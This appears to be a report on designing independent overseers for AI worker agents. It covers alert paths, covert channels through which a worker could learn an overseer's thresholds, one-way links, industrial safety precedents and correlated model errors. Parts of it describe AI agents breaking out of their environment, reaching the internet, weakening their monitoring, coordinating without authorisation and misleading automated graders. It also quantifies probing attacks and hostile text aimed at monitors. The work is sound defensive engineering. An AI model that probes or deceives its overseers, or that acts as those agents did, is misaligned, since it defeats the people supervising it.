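### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has removed the package store from the containers its research agents use. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network controls, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing any shared services the agents can still reach, and adding controls to stop agents from changing their own network limits.

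The company is extending its monitoring to every task in which a model can use tools. It is also adding sensors on the host machines, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic tests of whether the controls still work.

More monitoring wouldn't have helped on 27 June unless somebody had acted on it. OpenAI is therefore writing rules about which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and about who can decide to stop a test. It is also building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, and working on a system that ends a test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time.

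OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but it's the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and the outside researchers didn't examine the planned changes. Evidence published since then is mixed. The monitor quickly flagged the model that reached the open internet in September, but in October OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened parts of the monitoring.

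### Alerts that avoid the monitored network

An alert can also fail to reach anyone, particularly if it travels over the network that has the problem. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copies itself between machines, infected the network at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The plant belonged to FirstEnergy, whose alarm software failed before the blackout seven months later.

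The worm produced so much traffic that the plant's computers couldn't communicate, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003). A display of the reactor's main safety readings was down for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and the plant's process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Operators use both systems to follow pressure and temperature during an accident, CBS News reported, although neither formally counts as safety equipment. Nobody was in danger because the reactor had been shut down for almost a year and the worm didn't affect the plant's control and protection functions. The display also had an analogue backup that kept working, according to OODA Loop (2003).

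The worm disabled the display by flooding the network it depended on, without having to break into the display itself. The company's firewall would have blocked the worm, but a consultant's line into the company's network bypassed the firewall. The NRC had warned plants about such connections a year earlier. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the warning but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done.

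Afterwards, the plant required staff to document every outside connection and put a firewall between its own network and the company's. The NRC already had a stricter rule for systems formally classified as safety-related. These must be isolated or able only to send data, OODA Loop (2003) reported in September. A data diode can enforce the send-only restriction in hardware.

A worker agent could do the same thing by accident. If it ran a script that made millions of requests, it could delay both the records sent to the overseer and the alerts sent to the engineer.

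NIST's control SC-7(13) recommends putting security tools on physically separate subnetworks, which connect to the rest of the system only through managed interfaces such as firewalls and gateways. NIST's reason is to prevent adversaries from discovering how an organisation analyses attacks. Davis-Besse provides another reason, which is that separate tools can keep working when the main network doesn't. A company that rents its machines from a cloud provider usually can't lay its own cables, but it can give the overseer a separate virtual network. This gives weaker protection because both networks still depend on the provider's equipment.

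The route to the engineer needs the same care. Companies often send alerts through the chat service their staff already use. If the worker has an account there, it might be able to read an alert about itself or post a message saying the problem is over. Another NIST control, SC-11, addresses a similar risk at login by requiring an isolated path between the user and the system's security functions, so that an untrusted program can't read or change what the user enters. Pressing Ctrl, Alt and Delete to log in to a computer is a familiar example.

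The overseer should have an out-of-band route for alerts, one that doesn't use the monitored network. It could page the engineer over the mobile phone network, from an account that no worker can use. The page needs only a case number and an urgency level, and the engineer can look up the details on a machine that the worker can't reach. If nobody acknowledges the page within ten minutes, the system can call a second engineer and, if that engineer doesn't respond either, pause the worker.

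The company should check that the two routes are separate. A paging service is a poor backup if its messages leave the building through the same connection as the chat service, or if the engineer has to log in to it through an identity provider that has just failed. A weekly test page would reveal a broken route, but the company would have to disconnect the main network during the test to find out whether the paging service depends on it.

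### How much can a yes or no reveal?

The worker has to find out whether each of its actions went ahead, because it can't work otherwise. If it learns nothing else, each answer carries at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. For a worker that takes 10,000 actions a day:

> 10,000 actions × 1 bit = 10,000 bits = 1,250 bytes = 1.25 kilobytes

This is about 200 words of English. The real figure is usually much lower because the worker can predict most of the answers. If the overseer blocks one action in 100 at random, each answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, and a day's answers total about 100 bytes.

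The limit holds only if the worker sees nothing except the answer. If it can also distinguish 16 waiting times, each answer can carry four more bits, and the limit rises to 6.25 kilobytes a day. A written explanation of a single refusal can carry hundreds of bits.

Lampson's remedy for such leaks was masking, which prevents the confined program from controlling what goes into the channel. Here the gateway could release every answer after exactly 20 seconds, so the wait would reveal nothing. But routine calls that needed two seconds would take ten times as long. Lampson recognised that masking could be inefficient and suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a more efficient alternative. If the gateway released every answer after either five seconds or 20, the wait would carry at most one extra bit, and routine calls would take only five seconds.

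Even a few bits can reveal something important. Suppose the overseer blocks exports above a threshold somewhere between one and a million customer records. A worker that halved the range with each attempt could find the threshold with 20 yes-or-no answers, or 2.5 bytes. The limit on information is therefore most useful for protecting large secrets, such as the overseer's whole prompt. To protect a single threshold, the company has to notice the repeated attempts.

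Delaying the overseer's answers slows down a worker that needs each answer before it can choose its next attempt, although it doesn't reduce the number of bits the answers carry. With an hour's delay, 20 attempts take 20 hours instead of a few minutes, so a person has time to notice. But the worker must then either wait an hour for every action or act before the overseer has decided.

If the gateway batches its answers, giving one for every 100 actions, the worker gets 100 answers a day and the limit falls from 1.25 kilobytes to 12.5 bytes. But one bad action then blocks the other 99. A batch also takes about 14 minutes to fill, and a coding agent usually needs the result of one command before it can write the next. Batching works better for actions that don't depend on each other, such as sending 100 emails.

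Each of these limits applies to a single worker. If 200 workers can pool what they learn, their combined limit is 250 kilobytes a day, and once one of them discovers a threshold, they all know it. Wijk and colleagues found that some of the agents on OpenAI's message board risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. Restricting feedback is therefore much less effective if the workers can talk to each other.

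A company could also have the overseer refuse actions without explaining why. NIST recommends giving no explanation when a message fails a format check, because an explanation could help an attacker. But if the overseer doesn't tell an honest worker why it refused an action, the worker can't correct its mistake and may waste hours trying alternatives. It seems better to tell the worker which rule it broke, without revealing the threshold or the overseer's reasoning.

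### Hostile text in the evidence

Even if the company closed every other channel, the overseer would still have to read the evidence, and the worker writes much of it. The worker's code might include a comment that the security team has already approved the code, or an instruction to the overseer. The company can't simply remove such text, because the overseer may need it to understand what the worker did.

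An access check may not catch hostile text because, as Brömme points out, the action that produced the text may be authorised and follow every rule. Letting information flow only from the worker to the overseer protects the overseer's settings from direct changes, but it doesn't stop hostile text, which travels in the permitted direction.

When OpenAI reviewed the models involved in the Hugging Face incident, it found that they had sometimes produced output meant to mislead the automated graders, but it found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers.

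Brömme's answer is to divide the overseer's work so that the part that reads hostile text has no power. If the worker changed the company's login code, the process might go like this:

1. Plain software records the time of the change and the file that the worker changed, and copies the new code without interpreting it.
2. A language model reads the code and reports that it looks harmless. The model can't change the rules, the settings, the evidence or earlier findings. It holds no keys and can't approve or block anything.
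3. Separate software applies the rules, which require a person to approve any change to the login code. It finds no approval in the approval system's records, so it issues a finding.

If a comment in the code claimed that the security team had approved the change, the model might believe it. The finding would still be the same, because the software in the last step checks for approval only in the approval system.

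This arrangement limits what hostile text can do, but the text can still change the model's report. Brömme sums this up as "Isolation bounds authority, not trust." A simple rule can't determine whether the new code contains a hidden way to log in, so that finding has to depend on the model's report. A comment that misleads the model can then produce a wrong finding without changing anything the company has isolated.

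Brömme therefore recommends recording where each of the model's claims came from and limiting how much weight the rules give those claims. The company could go further and let the model's report raise an alarm but never cancel one. Hostile text could still cause false alarms or hide a problem that only the model would have noticed, but it couldn't undo a finding from the rules. Engineers would, however, have to deal with every false alarm from the rules, including those the model could correctly have dismissed.

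## Can information be made to flow only one way?

A worker that gets only a yes or a no still learns something from every answer. With one-way flow, which is stricter, records travel from the worker to the overseer and nothing travels back along the same route. Engineers have built such links for decades, but blocking all return information is hard, because even a receipt for a message carries information to the sender.

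### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave an exact definition in 1982, which they called noninterference. One party doesn't interfere with another if none of its actions changes what the other can observe. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets this out for a simple machine that takes one action at a time, changes its state and returns a result. For the overseer and the worker, the definition is:

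> worker's view of a run = worker's view of the same run with the overseer's actions deleted

Suppose a run consists of five actions:

1. The worker reads a file.
2. The overseer opens the record of that call.
3. The worker runs a test.
4. The overseer writes a finding.
5. The worker deploys its code.

Deleting the overseer's actions leaves 1, 3 and 5. The worker should get the same file, test result and reply to its deployment in both versions, and this must hold for every possible run. If the finding filled a disk that the two agents share, the deployment would fail in the full run and succeed in the shortened one. The overseer would then have interfered with the worker, although neither agent broke an access rule.

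The definition covers the shared disk even if nobody thought of it beforehand, but it covers only the results that somebody included in the description of the machine. Rushby's machine has no clock, so a slow reply counts as the same result as a fast one unless the engineer adds waiting time to the results. The machine also always responds to the same actions in the same way. Because real cloud services don't, an engineer would have to compare how likely each result is in the two versions.

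One could also demand the reverse:

> overseer's view of a run = overseer's view of the same run with the worker's actions deleted

Blocking all information from the worker to the overseer would protect the overseer from the worker completely, but the overseer then couldn't detect anything the worker did, even deleting the customer database.

### Secrecy rules and integrity rules

Older rules restrict individual reads and writes. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote a set for the US military to protect secrets. Their rules bar a program from reading anything above its own secrecy level or writing to anything below it. Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to protect data from corruption. His strict version bars a program from reading anything less trustworthy than itself or writing to anything more trustworthy.

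The overseer should be both more secret and more trustworthy than the worker, so the two sets of rules disagree about every flow between them:

| Flow | Bell and LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer reads the worker's records | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Overseer sends the worker a pause | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Worker reads the overseer's prompt | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Worker overwrites the overseer's prompt | Allowed | Forbidden |

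Bell and LaPadula's rules allow the worker to overwrite the prompt because doing so reveals no secrets. A company that applied both sets of rules would allow no information to flow.

A monitor has to break strict Biba because its job is to read data less trustworthy than itself. The company can limit the damage by making an exception only for reading the records and keeping the ban on the worker's writes. Biba also described a milder version, in which a program that reads untrustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer write to anything above it. This fits the divided overseer that Brömme recommends, where the model that reads the worker's text can't change the rules or earlier findings.

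More generally, Rushby objects that a system can follow access rules to the letter while defeating their purpose. The rules also describe a mechanism, so they offer no guidance where that mechanism falls short. Noninterference describes the result the mechanism is supposed to achieve.

### What one-way flow protects

If information flows only from the worker to the overseer, the worker can't learn the overseer's thresholds or suspicions through that link. A one-way link also protects the worker's systems. If an attacker took over the overseer, or a bad update made it malfunction, it couldn't damage the company's product through the link.

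A one-way link doesn't protect the overseer's judgement from hostile text. It also doesn't fully protect the overseer's software, since a malformed record could exploit a flaw in the program that unpacks it. But an attacker who got in this way would receive no replies showing whether the attack had succeeded, and couldn't send stolen records back along the link.

An overseer behind a one-way link cannot request more information. If OpenAI's investigative agent were behind such a link, it could search only the transcripts that had already been sent. The gateway therefore has to send everything the overseer might later need, and the overseer's side has to store it.

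### Why a receipt is a return channel

The simplest one-way link is a software interface that lets the overseer read the worker's log but not write to it. This protects the log from the overseer, but every read requires a request, and the machine that answers can record which entries were requested and when. If the worker could see those requests, it might notice that the overseer had just reopened the records of last night's database export. To avoid this, a gateway can copy every record to a store on the overseer's side, which the overseer can search without the worker noticing.

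Sending copies creates a different problem. Ordinary network connections are reliable because the receiver acknowledges what arrives and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. These acknowledgements travel back to the sender, and the receiver can choose when to send them.

At the US Naval Research Laboratory, Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, calculated how much a receiver could leak in this way. In their example, the buffer between the two sides is full, so the sender gets its next acknowledgement only when the receiver removes a message. The receiver can do this after one unit of time to signal a 0, or after two units to signal a 1. If N(k) is the number of different signals that take exactly k units:

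> N(k) = N(k − 1) + N(k − 2)

This is because every signal ends either in a 0, which takes one unit, or in a 1, which takes two. The formula produces the Fibonacci numbers. Ten units have room for 89 different signals, or about 6.5 bits, and over a long period the rate approaches:

> log₂((1 + √5) ÷ 2) ≈ 0.69 bits per unit of time

If a unit is one millisecond, the receiver can leak about 7.5 megabytes a day. That is 6,000 times the 1.25 kilobytes that a worker could learn from yes-or-no answers to 10,000 actions. Using more than two waiting times would raise the limit to one bit per unit.

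An honest overseer would reveal only how busy it was. It would leak more only if it cooperated with the worker or an attacker controlled it. A company might worry about this if both agents run on the same model, or if it thinks an attacker could use hostile text to take over the overseer.

The sender could do without acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz considered two ways to do this. The receiver can read the sender's memory at intervals, but then the sender can't determine when it is safe to delete a message. Or the sender can write into the receiver's memory, but it gets no confirmation that the message arrived intact. In either case, the sender can't detect whether the receiver has crashed.

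### The Pump

Kang and Moskowitz proposed a compromise, a trusted device called the Pump that sits between the two sides. If the company put one between the gateway and the overseer, it would work like this:

1. The gateway sends a record, and the Pump puts it in a buffer.
2. The Pump waits for a random time and then acknowledges the record to the gateway.
3. Separately, the Pump passes records from the buffer to the overseer. The overseer's acknowledgements go no further than the Pump.
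4. The Pump keeps a running average of the overseer's response times and uses it to set the average length of the random waits.

If the overseer slows down, the gateway does too, so the buffer rarely fills up. But the gateway can't work out any single response time from one acknowledgement. The random waits have no fixed maximum, because if they did, the overseer could send a clear signal by holding up the buffer for longer than that.

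The overseer can still affect the average, so a little information gets through. Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case leak at less than 1/n of that for an ordinary link, where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. With 1,000 messages and a time unit of one millisecond, the limit falls from 1,000 bits a second to one. That is still 10.8 kilobytes a day, which is plenty for leaking a prompt. The 1/n figure is an estimate based on three strategies an attacker might try, and they acknowledged that a full analysis of one of them would be quite complicated.

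The laboratory later built the Pump. In *The Pump*, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck looked back after more than ten years and reported difficulties in manufacturing and certifying the device.

### The data diode

A data diode physically removes the return path. An optical fibre carries light from a source at the sending end to a detector at the receiving end. The sending end has no detector and the receiving end has no light source, so a stolen password or software fault on the receiving side cannot make it send light back.

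The guarantee assumes that the hardware is what the manufacturer claims and that the two sides have no other connection. The second assumption fails more easily. A connection like the consultant's line into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which bypassed the firewall, would also bypass a diode.

Ordinary network software doesn't work across a diode, because it waits for acknowledgements that never come, so engineers put a small computer at each end. The one on the sending side acknowledges the gateway's records and then transmits them without waiting for a reply. Its acknowledgement therefore confirms that the records reached the diode, but not that they reached the overseer.

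Some of them won't. Data crosses the link in packets, and if the link loses one packet in 1,000 at random, a record of 100 packets often arrives damaged:

> 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If the sender transmits every packet three times, the overseer misses a packet only when all three copies are lost, which happens once in a billion packets. For a record of 100 packets:

> 100 × 0.001³ = 0.0000001, or one record in ten million

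This takes three times the capacity, and an error-correcting code does about as well with much less. The sender can add four spare packets to every 100, calculated so that any 100 of the 104 are enough to rebuild the record. The overseer then loses a record only if five or more of its packets go missing, which happens to about one record in 12 million.

Both calculations assume that packet losses are independent, but they often aren't. If the receiving computer stalls for a second, it may lose all three copies of a packet, or the whole group of 104. Sending the copies several seconds apart helps, but the overseer then sometimes gets a record late. The gateway should also number its records so that the overseer can detect a gap. The overseer can't ask for the missing record, but it can page an engineer to fetch the gateway's copy.

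### How does the overseer stop anything?

The main objection to one-way flow is that an overseer must be able to stop the worker, and a pause sends information back to the worker. A pause violates noninterference because the worker's next command fails, when it would have succeeded in the same run with the overseer's actions removed.

The company can deal with this in three ways. It can let the overseer only observe, and leave any response to a person. It can add a separate, narrow command path that acts on the infrastructure around the worker. Or it can have the overseer approve every action before it runs. The table compares these options for a worker that takes 10,000 actions a day, assuming the overseer needs two seconds to judge each action.

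| Design | What the worker can learn from the overseer | Delay to ordinary work | How long a harmful action can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Nothing directly, but it may learn from what the engineer does | None | Until a person responds, which could take up to an hour under OpenAI's targets |
| Observation with a command path | About 13 bits a day, if the overseer can pause it once a day | None until a pause | A few seconds after the record arrives, if the overseer keeps up |
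| Approval before every action | Up to 10,000 bits a day, and more from waiting times | About 5.6 hours a day | It never starts, if the overseer recognises it |

The 13 bits come from the timing of the pause. The overseer can pause the worker after any one of its 10,000 actions or not at all, which makes 10,001 possibilities:

> log₂(10,001) ≈ 13.3 bits

A pause shouldn't depend on the worker's cooperation, so the overseer should send the command to the gateway, not the worker. The worker could ignore a message asking it to stop, and that message could contain anything. The command to the gateway contains only the worker's number, the word "pause" and a signature, and the gateway discards anything in another format. When the gateway receives a valid command, it stops forwarding the worker's calls and asks the cloud provider to suspend its machine, so the worker finds out only that it can't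 do anything.

Rushby offers a version of noninterference that fits this design. In his example, an encryption device, messages from the secret side may reach the public side only through the encryption unit, except for their addresses, which take a bypass. Similarly, the company could require that an action by the overseer affects the worker only if the gateway acts in between. This property is hard to define correctly. Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt was wrong, and Rushby argued that a theorem in a later treatment by Haigh and Young was wrong too. The property also specifies only which route the information takes. Deciding what the gateway should let through is a separate problem, as Rushby notes about his own example.

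The gateway's short list of permitted commands limits what the worker can learn. A second diode on the command path, pointing the other way, would stop the worker from attacking the overseer through that path, but it would not add to this limit, because two diodes in opposite directions make an ordinary two-way connection.

For most companies, the best choice is probably a command path for routine work and prior approval for the few actions that are hard to undo. If one action in 100 needs approval, each day the approvals reveal at most 100 bits (ignoring waiting times) and delay the worker by a little over three minutes. Observation makes sense only where a mistaken pause could do more harm than an hour's delay.

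### What nuclear and process plants require

Nuclear plants have a similar problem. A reactor's safety system shuts the reactor down when ordinary control fails, so nothing in the rest of the plant should be able to interfere with it, but operators need to see its readings and sometimes send it commands. The system has several independent parts called divisions, so that one fault can't disable them all. In the NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2009), the regulator accepted two-way communication between a division and outside equipment on strict conditions, including these:

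- No outside signal may prevent or delay the safety function. The division has to contain its own protection against such signals, so that an outside fault can't disable it.
- One processor handles messages and another runs the safety function. They share a piece of memory, and the safety processor exchanges no acknowledgements and still finishes on time if it can't read that memory.
- The division accepts only messages in a fixed format. Nobody may send it new software instructions while its safety functions are in service.
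- A command that puts equipment into a safe state overrides every other command.

All four carry over to an overseer fairly well. In particular, a pause should override any instruction to continue, whoever sends it. But the NRC recognises that some equipment has no single safe state. A valve in a reactor's backup water supply may have to be open in one emergency and closed in another. Similarly, pausing a worker halfway through moving a database can be the wrong response.

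The conditions also show that a one-way link saves work. The NRC's *Highly Integrated Control Rooms*, an earlier draft, exempted systems from the rest of the section on communication if their only link to ordinary equipment was simple and one-way.

The NRC wrote these conditions mainly to guard against faults. It moved them into a regulatory guide in July 2023. A draft of that guide, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), leaves malicious attacks to the NRC's separate rules on cyber security. A company that fears deliberate interference from its worker would need to meet both sets of rules.

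IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants such as refineries, requires the safety system to be separate enough from the ordinary control system to preserve its integrity. It allows the two systems to exchange operating data and doesn't require a diode. NIST's control AC-4(7) specifies hardware that enforces one-way flow, but it is an optional enhancement.

Plants usually install diodes to protect the sender. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, describes data passing one way from the systems that run a plant to those used for monitoring and maintenance. A fault or intruder on the monitoring side then can't reach the plant. If the company copied this for its worker and overseer, the diode would protect the worker's systems from the overseer, which is useful but not the main concern.

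A reactor's safety system can block almost all outside data because it has its own temperature and pressure sensors. An overseer's closest equivalent is the gateway's record, and even that is full of text the worker wrote. However, the overseer can send its alerts through a one-way data diode, like those used in nuclear plants, so that nobody on the engineers' network can reach it by that route.

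### Triton and the maintenance path

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These Triconex controllers were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers got into the company's network, moved through the office and plant systems to the safety system, and installed malware now known as Triton. The malware gave them complete remote control of the safety system, so they could have prevented an emergency shutdown. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

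The plant escaped largely by luck. Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators then found the malware. The attackers later broke into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

The controllers accepted a new program only if somebody had turned a physical key to "PROGRAM", as Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems* explains. But the key was in that position during the attack, according to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, and the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, contrary to standard practice. Engineers need some way to load new programs, and at this plant that route was open when nobody should have been using it.

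Turning the key back wouldn't have removed the attackers. According to a US government report quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2018), the malware could change the controller's memory and run code regardless of the key's position. The controller's software evidently enforced the key's setting, and the attackers had changed that software. The NRC had already rejected this kind of lock for reactors in its 2009 guidance. Reactor staff may use a key switch to prevent changes, but it must interrupt the data line physically or through fixed circuitry. Such a switch would not have stopped the installation at the petrochemical plant, because it would also have been in the wrong position. However, turning it back would probably have cut the attackers off from the malware.

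The FBI now recommends a one-way gateway for any application that needs data from a safety system. It also recommends regular audits of the keys, an alarm whenever a key is set to "PROGRAM", and engineering workstations that never connect to any other network. The gateway alone isn't enough, because new programs have to be sent into the safety system.

A company could put a diode on the observation path and still let its deployment pipeline install a new prompt or model in the overseer at any time. It would be safer to keep the update path closed until two people approve a change, and to sound an alarm while the path is open. The overseer should be out of service during the update, with another overseer watching its workers. A company with ten overseers should update them one at a time, much as the NRC allows a workstation to change only one division at a time.

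In its own building, a company can have someone unplug the cable afterwards, but in a rented cloud the closest equivalent is a permission that expires after an hour. The provider's software enforces that permission, and the NRC doesn't accept that kind of lock for a reactor.

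## Does an isolated monitor judge independently?

Isolation doesn't prevent common-cause failures, which come from weaknesses the two agents share. A company could therefore build all five separations and still have an overseer that approves the worker's worst mistakes.

Such a weakness can lie in at least five places:

- The model. If one copy thinks that a folder open to "all signed-in users" is open only to the company's staff, when it is open to every customer of the cloud provider, the other copy probably will too.
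- The training data. Two different models may have learned from the same outdated manual.
- The author of their prompts. An engineer who forgot that contractors also have accounts will leave them out of both prompts.
- The supplier. One bad update can make both agents worse on the same day.
- The record. If the company's list of servers omits a backup server, the worker may delete files that the backup server needs, and an overseer that checks the same list will find no reason to object.

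### How often both are wrong

Suppose the worker and the overseer each judge whether a setting is safe, with error rates p₁ and p₂. The chance that both are wrong is the product of the two rates plus their covariance, which measures how far their errors coincide:

> P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + covariance
>
> covariance = r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if the two agents are wrong in exactly the same cases. If each is wrong 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 gives:

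> 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.02625, or about 2.6%

| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the worker's mistakes that the overseer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the overseer's errors and the worker's nearly triples the rate of joint failure. At 0.5, an overseer that is right 95% of the time misses more than half of the worker's mistakes. A company that tests its overseer on a general set of examples will measure the 95% but not the miss rate. To measure that, it has to test the overseer on mistakes that this particular worker has made.

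### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers relied on errors being independent long before anyone used AI agents. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. With only two versions, a disagreement can trigger a safe response. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

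*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run several million tests.

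The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, several students measured the angle between them and forgot that it could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then all involved programs from both universities, so separating the students by 3,000 miles had not prevented these faults. They suggested that some parts of a problem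 may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake.

Redundancy still helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. According to figures that Knight and Leveson published later, a single program failed on an average of 700 inputs in a million, while a majority of three failed on about 40. With independent failures, the majority would have failed on only about one.

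Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the programming process "casual", and that a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

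In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than any for which UCLA had published failure rates. They also pointed out that two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so one can't tell whether failures are independent by counting identical faults. They argued that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs could hardly differ.

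That is one side's account of the dispute, but other evidence supports it. NASA later led a study of 20 programs from four universities, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. One of the critics took part, and according to Knight and Leveson, the study also found that failures weren't independent. Neither study shows how much a stricter process would help, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that N-version programming was useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for the most critical systems, where failures must be extremely rare.

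### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with this. Using different models to write the versions may make them less alike, but only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to another set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong in the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had guessed at random. In the second set, the figures were 60% and 33%. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

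These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They aren't the correlation in the joint-failure formula, which depends on how often both are wrong in the first place. An overseer that has to work out the correct setting from ten possibilities may choose a different wrong one from the worker and raise an alarm by luck. That can't happen when the overseer only has to decide whether the worker's setting is safe, because there is only one wrong answer.

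Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that comes closer to the formula. In its simplest form, it compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

> similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree by chance on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this simple version equals the correlation in the joint-failure formula. Goel and colleagues refined it by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence.

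They then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's actual accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

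Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a problem for oversight because companies will want capable models both as monitors and as the agents being monitored. But the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now at least a year and a half old. Neither team tested a monitor watching an agent at work, where the record may contain clues that an exam question doesn't.

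*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a newer test, found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made their errors independently, a majority vote would be right over 99% of the time.

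Voting may be the wrong way to use several overseers, though. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. The majority was wrong on 15.7%, so at least one model answered correctly in about nine-tenths of those cases. An overseer only has to notice that something may be wrong, not find the correct answer. A company could raise an alarm whenever any of its overseers objects, if it can investigate the many objections that turn out to be mistaken.

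### Four of 63

Few developers explain how their checks are independent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about systems that act on a user's behalf, and only four clearly showed an independent validator. The evidence was partial in another 36 and unclear in 20, and the validator was absent in two. The question did not apply to the remaining document, which the paper's table leaves out.

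A document counted as clear only if it gave explicit evidence that the checker was separate from the part of the system that acted, or that the checker used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model a second time did not automatically qualify. One researcher did the main coding, and the paper reports no check by a second researcher.

The survey covers what developers write about, so it doesn't show that 59 of 63 agent systems lack an independent check. The 63 documents include benchmarks, governance frameworks and commentaries as well as descriptions of agents, and 46 are research papers, many of which had no reason to describe an overseer. Shi and DiFranzo say that developers may have controls they don't disclose. They also chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample doesn't represent agents in general. Developers did write more about other features. In the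 same documents, 40 clearly described the agent's tools and 37 clearly described its monitoring or records, so an outsider can often find out what an agent can do, but rarely whether anything independent checks it.

### What each remedy leaves shared

A company can use a different model family for the overseer than for the worker, add fixed rules in ordinary software, or have people check a sample of the worker's actions. Each removes some of the weaknesses that the overseer and worker share.

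| What the two may share | Different model family | Fixed rules | People checking a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Training data | Largely remains | Removed | Partly remains, since models learn from what people write |
| Author | Remains | Remains if the same engineer writes the rules | Removed if the reviewers didn't write the prompts |
| Supplier | Removed, unless one company hosts both | Removed | Removed |
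| Record | Remains | Remains, unless the rules use outside data | Remains, unless the reviewers inspect the systems themselves |

Using a different model family is the easiest way to separate the overseer, but it probably helps less than most people expect. In the smaller of Kim and colleagues' two question sets, typical models from different companies and with different architectures still chose the same wrong answer in about 40% of the cases where both were wrong. Sharing a company added about seven percentage points, and sharing an architecture about eight. A company also can't tell from the labels how different two models are. In the larger set, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A different family also doesn't help if the overseer checks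 the wrong place, as Cuadros and Maiga found when theirs missed 107 unauthorised components.

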